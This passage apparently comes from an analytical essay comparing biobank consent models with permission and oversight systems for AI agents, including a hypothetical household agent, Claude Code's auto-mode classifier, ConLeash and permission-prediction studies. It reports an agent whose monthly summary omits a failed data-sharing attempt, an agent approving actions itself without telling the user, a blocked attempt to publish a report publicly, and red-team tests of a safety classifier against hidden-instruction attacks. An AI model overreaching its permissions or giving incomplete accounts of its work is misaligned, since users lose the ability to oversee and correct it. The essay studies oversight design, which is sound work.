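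On 12 March, the provider adds a tool that lets the agent book and pay on travel websites. Maria had already asked it to look for trains for a visit to her parents in April. If the agent had ordinary standing access to her card, it might use the new tool straight away, since a booking would fit her instruction. Under the mandate, adding the tool suspends all purchases until she answers a question about it. Zhang and Zhang cite the move from browsing to buying as a change that can make an old grant stale. They add that this can happen even when the software has not changed, because the task has reached a stage with more serious consequences.

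Maria is travelling and does not see the question until 14 March, so that week's groceries do not arrive. She changes term 10 to let existing purchases continue while a new tool stays off. The question shows her original instruction, the trains the agent has found, the price and the refund conditions. She can refuse, approve this trip alone, or allow travel bookings until 31 May. Travel is outside the original ceiling, so saying yes creates a new grant. She approves the one trip, up to €220.

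The agent buys tickets for €212 the next day. It first tried another website, which took the family's names and dates of birth and then rejected the card. On 17 March, Luca says that he is working that weekend. Nobody had asked him, and his shifts were not in the family calendar. Maria withdraws the travel permission, but the tickets are non-refundable and the first website still has the family's details. Jenkins and colleagues describe the same problem with an agent that gives the user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and moves on to another.

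At the end of the month, the agent sends Maria a summary that lists the trip but leaves out the failed attempt. She learns about the attempt only because she opens the log.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for treating the two cases alike has five premises:

1. Both authorisations are open-ended, because nobody can say at the start everything they will cover.
2. Control later on makes up for what the person could not know at the start.
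3. The person learns enough, early enough, to use that control.
4. Withdrawal prevents most of the harm.
5. Withdrawing stays affordable.

If all five hold, an agent's principal should have the same kind of revisable authority as a biobank participant.

The claim that both are open-ended is the easiest to accept, but Maria, unlike a biobank, can sometimes avoid open-ended requests. If she tells the agent to buy a particular kettle from a particular shop for €30, she leaves hardly anything open and does not need an account for revising her choice. Tomašev and colleagues likewise think that short, predictable, unimportant tasks may not justify elaborate controls. The argument therefore applies to continuing assignments and to goals that the agent must work out how to achieve.

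Later control could make up for early ignorance in a strong or a weak sense. In the strong sense, the power to object turns a vague agreement into an informed one. This is hard to believe, because although Maria could stop the agent from reading her sister's emails on 6 March, that does not mean she had agreed to it on 4 March. In the weak sense, control limits how long a mistake can last. That is valuable when an agent repeats small tasks, such as weekly grocery orders. It helps much less when a single act does the damage, where the limits set at the start matter more than the power to revise them.

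Maria can step in only if she learns enough before the agent acts. Biobank projects move slowly, so a notice on a website can reach participants before researchers use their data. An agent's log tells her what it has already done. Only a question or a delay before the agent acts gives her a chance to intervene, and even that may not be enough. Jenkins and colleagues say that effective oversight requires the power and authority to intervene, an understanding of the situation, and procedures to follow. Maria had the authority to stop the booking, and the question was clear, but neither she nor the agent knew about Luca's shift.

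The premise about harm held for only one of her two withdrawals. Excluding her sister's messages ended an intrusion that would have continued, although the agent may have kept notes on what it had read. Withdrawing the travel permission prevented only future bookings, and she had no others planned. Even a perfect revocation would not have refunded the tickets already bought. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reversible acts, such as drafting an email, from irreversible ones, such as sending it, and a household agent regularly does both. Technical failures can weaken revocation further.

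Maria can easily withdraw her consent in March because she still knows how to order her own groceries. Withdrawing may be harder after she has relied on the agent for several years. An expiry date cannot solve this, because someone with no practical alternative will renew.

### How authorising action differs from permitting research

Without Maria's consent, the biobank would wrong her by studying her blood. Consent removes that objection. Pistilli and Trevelin call this one of two ways in which consent works, the other being to create obligations between people. A mandate goes further because it lets the agent change Maria's position towards people outside the arrangement. The agent can leave her owing money, committed to a dinner, or on bad terms with her daughter's teacher. When she ends the mandate, she still has to deal with whatever the agent agreed to, whereas leaving the biobank leaves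 her with no commitments to other people.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) draws on medical ethics differently, comparing an AI agent to a surrogate who makes decisions for a patient. This comparison fits better in one respect, since a surrogate exercises the patient's own authority. But surrogates usually step in because the patient cannot decide. Maria can, and she needs a way to take decisions back from the agent, which many patients with surrogates are too ill to do.

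CHRIS has its access committee and ethics board, but nobody independent considers whether Maria's agent should book a train, and this is a serious difference. Supporters of mandates can reply that other checks could take the committees' place. Zhang and Xu discuss independent auditors who would test agents against published requirements under public supervision. However, an auditor would approve an agent in general, whereas the CHRIS committees approve each project. Automated review does examine individual actions, but the company that supplies the agent often runs it. Maria would therefore have to depend more on her own revisions than CHRIS participants do on theirs. Those participants had a good experience, but committees had already screened the projects, so it is little evidence of how people would manage alone.

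Speed makes this harder. The agent sent the family's details to two websites within about a minute, too quickly for anyone reading the log to stop it. The mandate could slow the agent down by holding each email for ten minutes, allowing orders only in the evening, and requiring approval for anything non-refundable. Few household tasks are too urgent for these delays. Delaying the agent is less useful for protecting personal information, because giving a date of birth is a routine part of filling in a form, and an agent may fill in dozens of forms a week.

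Maria's sister and Luca never agreed to the mandate. When her sister wrote about a diagnosis, she was writing to Maria, not to a piece of software. Biobanks face a similar problem, since Maria's DNA also reveals facts about her relatives, and people have long employed secretaries without asking everyone who writes to them. These comparisons partly answer the objection, but a research committee can consider the relatives' interests before it approves a project, and a secretary who gossips may lose her job. Zhang and Xu treat messaging accounts as harder than shopping because the conversations contain information from people who have not delegated anything. Jenkins and colleagues leave open whose consent should govern an agent's effects on bystanders.

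Maria cannot settle what the agent may do to other people, however often she exercises her control over it, so the mandate has terms she cannot change. Sharing an agent can also limit her control. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that keeps access to a shared agent open as long as one independent authorisation remains valid. Under such a system, if Luca had also authorised the household agent, Maria's withdrawal might not stop it.

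An agent also has to interpret its own limits. In CHRIS, committees do this rather than the researchers who want the data. Maria's mandate allows "household goods", and the agent must work out whether that includes a €55 lamp or a present for a neighbour. A wrong guess can lead to overreach, an action beyond what she asked for. South and colleagues warn that models may interpret phrases such as "private emails" differently in different contexts. They recommend that a model translate the user's wishes into exact rules about accounts, files and operations. The user then checks the rules, and ordinary software enforces them. Similarly, Bucci and colleagues would not give an agent the power to spend if it only needs to check a bank balance.

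This is a good answer for shops, recipients and sums of money, but a much weaker one for an instruction such as "buy only what we need", which ordinary software cannot test. It also relies on Maria to notice mistakes in the translation, and South and colleagues accept that users may miss them.

Finally, the agent may be Maria's main source of information about what it did. Its March summary contained no false statements, but it would have left her unaware that a second company held her daughter's date of birth. Biobanks also report on their own work, but their committees and published papers let outsiders check it. A log outside the agent's control would provide a similar check, particularly if it drew on records from shops and email providers. Jenkins and colleagues caution that other organisations may control the necessary logs, and that a confident account from an agent can make people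 too ready to trust it. A busy agent may also produce more entries than anyone will read, so Maria might need a second system, preferably from another company, to summarise them. She can check the agent's spending against her card statement, but she has no similar record for the tone of a letter or the contents of a form.

### What the law of agency adds

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, offers a closer model than research ethics. In common-law countries, a principal can normally end an agent's authority at any time, even if she promised not to. She may owe damages for breaking the promise, but the authority still ends. The main exceptions protect people, such as lenders, who hold the authority as security for their own interests. The power to revoke follows from the idea that an agent acts on the principal's behalf and under her control, and it does not depend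 on how well she understood the arrangement at the start. Supporters of revocable mandates can rely on that idea without showing that later control makes early consent informed.

Under the same law, revoking an agent's authority does not cancel contracts the agent has already made. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, which South and colleagues discuss, a principal can also be responsible for acts that a reasonable outsider would think she had authorised. If a shop has filled the agent's orders for a year and nobody tells it that Maria has revoked the agent's authority, it may be able to hold her to a later order. She would therefore need to notify the shops as well as the agent. The token that South and colleagues propose would let the shops check the agent's authority themselves.

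It is uncertain how courts will apply these rules to AI agents. South and colleagues cite a Canadian dispute in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave a customer. The airline lost because the chatbot was part of its own digital services. The case concerned a company's software rather than a consumer's, but it suggests that Maria could not easily disown her agent by calling it a separate party.

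A human agent also has a duty to follow the principal's instructions, tell her what she needs to know and stop when she revokes his authority. She can sue him if he does not. Software cannot owe her anything, and Bucci and colleagues argue that an AI agent can never be the responsible party, so someone else would have to take on those duties. Zhang and Xu would make the company that provides the agent responsible for acts outside its scope and for failures to respect a revocation. If the agent bought more train tickets after Maria had withdrawn its permission, the company would be responsible for the cost.

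## The case for broad permission under strong oversight

Maria's household mandate left most of the supervision to Maria. Defenders of broad consent think that, at least in research, people shouldn't be given this job, and a body with the right expertise should make the later decisions.

### Objections to repeated choices

Pär Segerdahl writes on the blog of Uppsala University's Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics (2013) that if a large biobank asked donors to consent to every study, hundreds of thousands of people would become ethical gatekeepers for the rest of their lives. They would have to keep up with planned research on samples they might have given decades earlier, even though the researchers themselves could come and go.

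Segerdahl was discussing a 2013 article by three Norwegian ethicists, Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg, who examined six common arguments for dynamic consent and found each weaker than it looks. They feared that dynamic consent would encourage the therapeutic misconception, the mistaken belief that a study exists to benefit its participants. They also objected that it turns the ethical review of public health research into a private task for each donor. *Dynamic consent: a royal road to research consent?* (Bruns and Winkler, 2024) cites the same article for the worry that the choices would be trivial. A consent platform usually serves one study or biobank, so Maria would mostly choose between projects that differ in minor details.

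Supporters of dynamic consent could accept all this and still object that broad consent is uninformed. Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, reply that people often delegate choices, as when a diner lets a friend order for her. The diner doesn't need to know every dish, but she should know how her friend will choose and what her friend cares about. Likewise, Maria would need to know what the biobank is for, who decides about future studies and by what standards. This answers the objection well if the people choosing deserve her trust. But Maria may never hear what a committee approved, so she may be unable to judge its choices as the diner can judge her friend's once the meal arrives.

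Bruns and Winkler accept that donors could be given more information, but deny that this requires asking them to make more decisions. Under broad consent, a biobank can still announce every study, and donors who object can withdraw. Bruns and Winkler also reject the argument that more choices mean more autonomy. In their example, a donor named Melvin allows study A and refuses study B. He may have acted on a whim, pressed the wrong button, or refused study B because a woman leads it. The platform treats his refusal the same way whatever the reason, and Bruns and Winkler see no duty to honour a choice merely because he made it.

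The Melvin example would also count against asking people for consent to join a biobank. Melvin could refuse to join for equally bad reasons, and still nobody would be entitled to take his blood. Bruns and Winkler concede that the difficulty affects informed consent generally. They also use "dynamic consent" only for systems that request consent to every study, so their criticism largely does not apply to CHRIS. They accept that digital accounts can help people stay informed and withdraw.

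Sheehan and colleagues ask why participants, rather than researchers, should decide which choices are available. Customers should decide in a sandwich shop, because the shop succeeds by pleasing them. Airline passengers choose whether to fly, but cannot redirect the plane once it starts to taxi. Someone who volunteers overseas may be able to renegotiate her posting, but the organisers make the final decision because other people depend on the programme. Sheehan and colleagues think population research resembles the volunteer programme, since future patients lose out if participants change their preferences midway and make a study less effective.

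The comparison exaggerates the harm one donor can do. A biobank can usually run its next study without Maria, and Sheehan and colleagues would still let donors withdraw, on terms the researchers set beforehand. Refusals become a serious problem if they are common, or if the people who refuse differ from the rest in ways that bias the results.

Soulier's *Reconsidering dynamic consent in biobanking* (2019) is more concerned with decisions that people ought to make together. A biobank's research policy affects the public, but each donor answers only for herself, without debating the matter or giving reasons. Soulier doubts that adding up these private answers serves the public good, and warns that they could displace the deliberation of ethics committees. Researchers might also learn to market their projects to donors. Segerdahl's *In-depth critique of dynamic consent* stresses another of Soulier's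 points, that people who don't want to spend years in front of a screen may simply agree to everything, which would amount to the open-ended consent that the platform was supposed to replace.

### "Deep" broad consent and the reply from CHRIS

Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019), in *Broad consent for biobanks is best*, argue that broad consent suits the risks donors face. The main risk is a leak of personal information, which depends more on how the biobank stores and shares data than on what any one study investigates. Staff can explain that risk once, in person, and spend more time on it than if they had to ask again for every study. They can also make sure that nobody, such as a relative, is pressing the donor to agree, which a website can't do.

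However, Mikkelsen and colleagues don't think ordinary broad consent is good enough. It gives donors little chance to judge whether later research fits their values, and people may forget that they are in a biobank, which makes their right to withdraw of little use. They call for "deep" broad consent, which adds two things to the ordinary kind.

One addition is a separate, compulsory check on whether each study falls within what donors agreed to. A project could be scientifically sound and ethically acceptable in every other way and still fail this check. For the check to work, the consent form has to state the biobank's core values and any kinds of research it excludes. The other addition is regular updates to donors, perhaps once a year, on results and newly approved studies. The consent would lapse if the biobank stopped sending these updates.

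Mikkelsen and colleagues admit that a tightly defined scope will block some research that donors would have allowed if asked. Reviewers will also approve some studies that particular donors would have refused. The check is a separate step, but the biobank's own administrators would usually carry it out, with ethics boards stepping in where relevant, so the protection is weaker than the phrase "independent review" suggests.

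Mascalzoni and colleagues on the CHRIS team think Steinsbekk, Sheehan and Soulier have misunderstood how dynamic consent works in practice. They say that CHRIS participants make their choices within boundaries set by firm governance, and that the study's messages don't overwhelm them. Their reply answers the fear about ethics committees, at least for CHRIS. But Sheehan and colleagues allow renewed consent, updates and further contact under broad consent, as long as researchers design the arrangements, so by their standard CHRIS already practises broad consent.

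Others have openly proposed combining broad and dynamic consent. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts*, an interview study, recommends "dynamic broad consent", in which patients agree in general terms and an app tells them about finished and planned studies. They could withdraw completely or from particular studies. The main remaining dispute is whether patients who dislike one study may refuse it and stay in the biobank. Allowing this would also suit researchers who want to keep their data.

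### How automated review works

For agents, automated review takes the committee's place. Anthropic has published a detailed account of how this works in auto mode, a feature of its coding agent, Claude Code. A second model, the classifier, reviews riskier actions, so the user no longer receives routine permission prompts.

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains. On 22 October, the company announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps the next week, for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans. It justified the change partly with an experiment in which auto mode's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did.

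According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review by the classifier, and some of the user's standing rules also let actions through. Most other actions, such as running commands, fetching web pages and starting helper agents, go to the classifier. It first makes a quick decision, leaning towards refusal. If it would refuse, it examines the action again and reasons through the case before deciding.

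The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier steps. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence its decision, and neither can instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, which a separate check looks for. But the classifier lacks useful context. If the agent proposes to cancel a computing job that the user never named, the classifier has no way to determine whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. Research committees rely heavily on the researcher's own description of a project, so they accept the opposite risk, that a misleading description will persuade them.

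The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing safeguards on shared systems. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the user had to decide what to do next.

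After a block, Claude normally looks for a safer method or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to permission prompts, or stops if no user is available to answer them. If Anthropic's server was supposed to review an action but returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action, according to Anthropic's guide to permission modes.

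Users can lift most blocks by asking for the exact action. In an example from Anthropic's configuration guide, a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise the agent to overwrite the saved history of a project's code, but a direct instruction does. No request in the conversation can lift the ban on sending private code or passwords to outsiders, so the user has to leave auto mode, run the command herself, or replace the default list in her settings with one that omits the ban. Organisations can also set prohibitions that their staff cannot override.

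Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It also let through about nine of 52 real cases of overreach (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it could treat a request to tidy up proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history.

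Mikkelsen and colleagues want biobanks to make this same judgement separately, by asking whether a proposed use falls within what the person agreed to. The sample of 52 is small, but it suggests that reviewers can be good at spotting danger and still poor at interpreting consent, and a broad mandate depends on both abilities.

### Testing the parallel

The argument from delegation applies well to agents. Maria can reasonably let an agent choose a grocery delivery slot, just as the diner lets her friend order. Anthropic recommends auto mode for tasks where users "trust the general direction", which is close to what a biobank asks of its donors. But the company also warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety or replace human review of sensitive operations.

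Sheehan and colleagues would limit donors' choices because research serves future patients, but Maria's agent is supposed to serve Maria, so their argument about authority does not apply to her. By their own reasoning, she resembles the customer in the sandwich shop and should decide which choices she gets. Automatic review of her agent is therefore justified only if it protects her, and the people her agent deals with, better than her own supervision would.

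Research participants and users of AI agents also agree in different ways. Sheehan and colleagues require participants to understand what broad consent means and what is at stake. Claude Code users get a notice the first time the new default puts them in auto mode. In a terminal, the notice appears once, at the top of the session. Users can change the mode at any time, but someone who keeps a default has not necessarily decided to give an agent broad authority. Bruns and Winkler are open to an opt-out system for health research because of its public benefits, but that reason hardly applies to Maria's shopping.

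The most serious difference is that a research ethics committee should be independent of the researcher whose project it judges, while Anthropic makes both the agent and, by default, the model that reviews it. Anthropic also writes the fixed part of the reviewer's instructions. Recent versions let users choose another model as the reviewer, but the fixed instructions still come from Anthropic.

Anthropic also decided how cautious the classifier should be, which is like a biobank researcher deciding how strict the ethics committee should be. In Anthropic's tests, the quick first check missed 6.6% of the overreach cases and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second check cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. This may be sensible, because frequent false alarms could drive users to turn the checks off. But Anthropic also benefits when its agent works without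 interruption, and it reports that business users who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

Anthropic has reasons to be careful, since a destructive agent would lose it customers. Outside groups have also tested its safeguards. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier, suggested improvements and tested it again, partly with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Unseen attacks are valuable because the company can't tailor its system to them. Across all the attacks, the share that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using hidden instructions to try to hijack the agent, and no attempt succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. But Anthropic commissioned the work, and neither tester could refuse permission, as an ethics committee can.

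### What independent oversight would require

Sheehan and colleagues list expertise, independence, openness and representation among the principles of good research governance. A committee applying these principles to agents could not rule on every email or purchase in time, so software would still have to check individual actions while an independent body supervised the software. That body could approve the blocking rules, decide how many missed cases are acceptable, and test the software with cases the company had not seen. In CHRIS, committees similarly approve projects rather than watch each calculation.

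This would work only if the company could not dismiss the body or ignore its decisions. The body would also need to see a sample of the actions the reviewer allowed, because the more harmful mistakes are among them. Claude Code keeps a list of recently blocked actions, which helps users find cases where the classifier was too strict. Checking the allowed actions would mean reading private conversations, so the body would need either users' permission or a reliable way to remove personal details.

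Representation is harder to arrange. Anthropic's rules protect shared computer systems, but a user's explicit instruction can override most of these rules, and nobody consults the other people who use the systems. In Maria's household, those people would be Luca and her sister. An independent body could include people who deal with agents but did not choose to use one, much as the CHRIS committee that reviews major changes includes participants.

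Maria could instead buy a reviewer from another company. That company would have less reason to favour the agent's maker, but two companies would then read her messages, and she would have to judge whether the reviewer was any good. Anthropic's published test results wouldn't help her do so, because they concern software development and don't measure how often a reviewer would miss an email to a teacher that went beyond what she wanted.

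## The case for rules about when to be asked

Under broad consent, a committee makes later decisions, while a revisable account leaves many of them to Maria. She could also choose in advance which decisions she wants to be asked about, and settle the rest with a general yes or no.

### Meta-consent in research

In *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, the ethicists Ploug and Holm (2017) want researchers to ask patients before using their records. Patients can then reject a study's purpose, avoid harms such as stigma, protect their privacy and keep trusting the professionals who hold the records. But people asked about every study may start answering out of habit, which Ploug and Holm call routinisation, and they argue that a habitual answer protects none of those interests. They therefore propose meta-consent, which lets people choose which requests get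 their attention.

Under this model, a person picks one of four settings for each type of data and each type of research. "Never allowed" blocks all such use, and "always allowed" permits all of it. "Ask always" requires a new request for each project, while "ask rarely" gives broad consent to a category of research. The person can change these settings at any time, and the system regularly sends reminders to review them.

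In May 2016, Ploug and Holm invited 1,000 Danish adults to try the model in a phone app, and 221 completed it, typically in about four and a half minutes. For public research, 45% chose "always allowed" and 30% chose "ask always". For private commercial research, the figures were 15% and 62%. No more than about 4% refused any category outright, and 89% thought it important for citizens to have such choices.

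These answers support the claim that people want different treatment for different uses. However, respondents knew that their choices had no real effect, and nobody received the requests that "ask always" would produce. If 62% of a population chose to be asked about every commercial study, people could return to answering without thought. Ploug and Holm expect some people to relax their settings once the requests arrive. They also measured only whether people felt they understood the choices. People comfortable with apps were probably more likely to take part.

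Dynamic meta-consent stores these rules in a dynamic consent account, and software applies them to each proposed study. If Maria always allows public research on her hospital records, the software approves a matching study on her behalf. If she refuses commercial use, it rejects a company's request. It sends her a question only about the kinds of study she has chosen to decide on herself, and she can change the rule behind any decision. The philosopher Neil Manson, a persistent critic of meta-consent, notes in *The biobank consent debate* (2018) that Ploug and Holm themselves accept that dynamic consent could absorb their idea, which would make the two models substantially the same.

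Automatic decisions depend on how somebody classifies the study. *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* raises this problem and suggests that patients could help define the categories. A university study paid for by a drug company might count as public or commercial, and Maria's rule would give opposite results in the two cases. Her rules can also conflict. If she always allows research on her samples but wants to be asked about anything commercial, both rules apply to a company's study of her samples. Applying the stricter rule would be the safer default.

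### Does a biobank owe people this choice?

Manson thinks a biobank need not offer a different form of consent just because participants would prefer it. A participant might also prefer to receive a free laptop, but that doesn't oblige the biobank to provide one. He also imagines someone asking to borrow a camera for a long holiday and warning the owner that he will be out of reach. She may refuse to lend it, but he does her no wrong by proposing those terms. Likewise, a biobank may offer only broad consent, provided that broad consent is ethically adequate, and people who dislike it can decline to take part.

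Manson also expects meta-consent to be expensive. Even if most participants choose broad consent, the biobank must be ready to ask any of them about each study, because they can change their settings. If 30,000 people want to be asked, researchers must wait for replies from all of them, and they will be distracted by other things. Manson has no precise cost figures, and he accepts that a biobank might still find meta-consent useful for recruitment or public trust.

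Ploug and Holm replied in a 2019 article, also titled *The biobank consent debate*, that Manson's account of the costs is incomplete and that he misunderstands how biobank research works. In *The 'Expiry Problem' of broad consent for biobank research* (2020), they add that broad consent goes out of date as research methods, purposes, types of data and governance change. They propose a single national platform, which they think would avoid Manson's objections about cost. That is plausible for Denmark, where people already have a personal identification number and an official electronic mailbox, but the platform would not ensure that people respond to consent requests. In *The case against meta-consent* (2020), Manson still holds that biobanks may offer the model but do nothing wrong by leaving it out.

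An objection to broad consent, reported in *Ethical Issues in Consent for the Reuse of Data*, also applies to meta-consent. Choosing how to consent does not make it easier to know what the future uses will be. Ploug and Holm reply that anyone who wants details can choose to be asked, but people who choose "always allowed" are still no better informed than those who give ordinary broad consent.

Manson's worry about cost matters much less for an AI agent. If Maria doesn't answer her agent, she delays her own task, not a study meant to help other people. A company must still build and maintain the settings, but one design can serve all its customers. The camera argument applies more readily to AI agents. A company that offers only coarse settings may not wrong Maria, as long as she can refuse the product or choose another.

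### Allow, ask or never

The equivalent for an agent is a set of standing rules. Maria might allow orders from her three usual shops, require the agent to ask before any non-refundable purchase, and forbid it to send anything to her employer. Michael and Roesner's survey, *How Agents Ask for Permission*, traces how 21 research proposals and open-source systems handle such rules, from the user's choice to the point where software blocks an action.

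Systems differ in how they let users state these rules. Some offer a short menu, such as "always", "once" and "never". Others accept ordinary language, label data as private or public, or provide a form for more detailed rules. AgentSpec lets users write the policy as code, which few people could do. A menu is easier to use, but it may not let the user set a rule specific to their employer.

The system then turns the statement into a policy that software can apply. It can translate a menu choice directly, but if Maria writes her rule in a sentence, a model may have to translate it, as in the scheme South and colleagues recommend. Some systems skip her statement and predict a policy from the task she has given the agent.

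When the agent proposes an email, something must compare it with the policy. Ordinary software can check the recipient against a list and give the same result every time. Another model can judge whether the email breaks the rule, which helps with vague instructions but makes the result less predictable. Or the system can show Maria the email and let her decide.

Of the 21 systems, twelve make rules easier to set, eleven express their policies in a formally defined way, and twelve enforce them predictably, either through ordinary software or by asking the user. None fully does all three, so Maria may have to choose between a rule that is easy to write and one whose effects she can rely on.

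Maria also needs to be able to change a standing rule. Otherwise, it is like a tiered consent form that she fills in once and cannot get back. Only six of the research systems clearly let users alter or revoke a permission after setting it, and two of those allow changes only between sessions. Two other systems update their policies from users' decisions during a task but give users no way to prevent or undo the updates.

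Michael and Roesner tested Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex in May and June 2026, and found that most of these commercial agents allowed such changes, with some exceptions. Users could not withdraw Cowork's access to a folder during a session, and a reopened session kept its old access. ChatGPT's agent mode accepted no permission rules for its remote browser.

Claude's "Needs approval" setting was also misleading, because Claude sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft, without telling the user. When the researchers asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their request. The other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users had no way to ensure that they would be asked every time.

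Companies change these products quickly. In the same tests, ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, and users could not approve actions in advance. OpenAI's settings for connected apps now offer advance approval.

### An approval with a boundary

An "Always allow" button often applies to a whole tool, so someone who uses it to let an agent search one folder may also have let it search the entire computer. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, which attaches a boundary to each approval and checks each action before the tool carries it out. ConLeash works with the Model Context Protocol, a common standard through which agents use outside tools such as email and file storage.

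Suppose an employee asks an agent to answer a customer's question about a product. She first types an instruction never to send files from outside the project folder to external recipients. A model turns the instruction into a formal rule and, in a separate request, writes test cases for it. If the rule fails a test, the model must rewrite it.

The agent then proposes to search the sales folder for prices. ConLeash describes the action by four properties: where the information comes from, where it will go, whether it is sensitive, and what the action does, such as reading, writing or deleting. A model makes this classification, but ordinary software makes the decision that follows. If φ is the new action and φ′ is one the user has already allowed, the test is

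φ ⊑ φ′ if and only if source ⊑ source′, destination ⊑ destination′, sensitivity ⊑ sensitivity′ and effects ⊑ effects′

where ⊑ means "falls within". All four conditions must hold. Permission to read a folder therefore does not cover deleting from it, and permission to search for prices does not cover emailing them.

The employee hasn't allowed anything yet, so ConLeash asks her. She can approve the search once or choose a wider boundary, such as reading anything in the sales folder. Her choice becomes a rule for later actions.

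| What the agent proposes | How it compares with her choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search the sales folder for prices | No permission covers it | ConLeash asks, and she allows reading in that folder |
| Search the sales folder again | Inside the boundary | It goes ahead without a question |
| Search her whole home directory | Outside the boundary | ConLeash asks again |
| Compress a private file found there and email it to an outsider | Breaks her prohibition | ConLeash blocks it |

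ConLeash can catch the last action because it tracks sensitive information from one step to the next, so compressing a file does not remove its "sensitive" label. A prohibition overrides any permission. If the most specific rules covering an action conflict, ConLeash asks the user. A meta-consent system could handle a company's study of Maria's samples in the same way.

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on records of 50 working sessions by six software developers. The sessions contained 291 actions that crossed a boundary, and ConLeash caught 278 of them. Granting permission for a whole tool caught none, and Claude Code's auto mode caught six. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder from another, and auto mode treated the deletion as an ordinary file operation. But the comparison favours ConLeash, because the researchers counted crossings using ConLeash's own definition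 of a boundary. Automated review looks mainly for dangerous actions, and many of these crossings may have been harmless.

Some limits are difficult to express in ConLeash. For example, it cannot represent "allow for today", so it could not enforce the expiry date in Maria's mandate. It also depends on a model to classify actions, so it may apply a rule correctly to an action that the model has misdescribed.

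### What sixteen people did with it

Li and colleagues also compared ConLeash with ordinary prompts that offered "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow" for a whole tool. They recruited 16 people through university mailing lists and LinkedIn. Before the comparison, 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully.

Each person spent about an hour on a video call with a researcher. They did three tasks with each kind of prompt, in a balanced order, using recordings of an agent's actions. In three more tasks, they wrote their own prohibitions for a live agent. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48. The failures involved vague wording, such as "don't touch my photos".

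With ConLeash, participants chose a standing permission limited by a boundary in 46.3% of their decisions. With the ordinary prompts, they chose "Always Allow" for the whole tool in 13.3% of decisions. Under ConLeash, earlier choices settled 41.9% of the agent's tool calls without a new prompt. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

The study gives good reason to think that people will use limited standing permissions if a prompt offers them. Fifteen of the 16 participants followed the same pattern, and everyone tried both designs, so a few unusual people did not produce the difference. The study does not show that participants chose the right boundaries. The ordinary prompts offered no limited permission, so the higher figure may partly reflect how many people already wanted one.

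The preference is weaker evidence. The 16 participants were not a random sample, and they gave their opinions in a session run by one of ConLeash's creators. Even in a random sample of that size, the same answers would be compatible with true support anywhere from about 70% to almost 100%. Most of their decisions concerned recorded tasks rather than their own files. An hour is also too short to show whether people would still read ConLeash's longer prompts after a month, or go back and narrow a boundary they had drawn too widely.

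### Predicting the answer

Even good rules leave gaps, which a system could fill by predicting what the person would say. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this with 203 people who imagined training a personal assistant. For each piece of data, participants could tell the assistant to always share, share but ask next time, refuse but ask next time, or never share.

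The researchers gave a model each person's earlier choices, some facts about the person, and confident predictions based on people who had chosen similarly. The model then predicted the person's answers to questions it had not seen, and was right 85.1% of the time across 181 participants. A program that granted every request would have been right 69% of the time, because participants had granted 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the test. With no record of a person's choices, the model scored 66.9%, slightly worse than granting everything. With one to four earlier answers, it scored 77.7%.

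The model's errors matter more than its average accuracy. It wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. When it answered only where it was very confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered only 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user. It predicted perfectly whether people would share their hobbies, but was right only 59% of the time about payment details, where a mistake would usually matter more.

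Wu and colleagues tested the model only on "always" and "never" answers. On average, participants chose "always" for about 34% of the data that the tools needed and "never" for about 11%. They wanted the assistant to ask again about the rest, which was more than half. The test therefore left out the decisions that participants had most clearly reserved for themselves.

A person's past choices may also be a poor guide to what she would want if she understood the request. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed some data, they shared it about 78% of the time. A model trained on those choices will repeat the mistake, which will then count as a correct prediction.

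General facts about a person are an even weaker basis for predicting their choices. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) gave nine models information about people's backgrounds, experience with AI and attitudes to privacy, but not their past choices. The best model matched only 40.4% of the answers 1,000 people gave about sharing data. Most questions had four or five possible answers, so this figure is not directly comparable with Wu and colleagues' result.

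Better models might reduce these errors, but a more basic objection is that correctly predicting someone's consent is not the same as having it. A neighbour who correctly guesses that Maria would lend him her car still has no permission to take it. His guess is evidence about her preferences, but she gives permission by deciding, and he would be acting before she had decided anything. A standing rule is different because she has chosen it herself, even though she has not seen every case it will cover.

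Supporters of prediction can reply that Maria may consent to the predictor. She could let it decide who sees her calendar but require it to ask her about money or her daughter's details. Its authority would then come from her, like that of the friend who orders for the diner. Wu and colleagues also propose returning uncertain cases to the user and letting her correct the assistant or revoke a permission.

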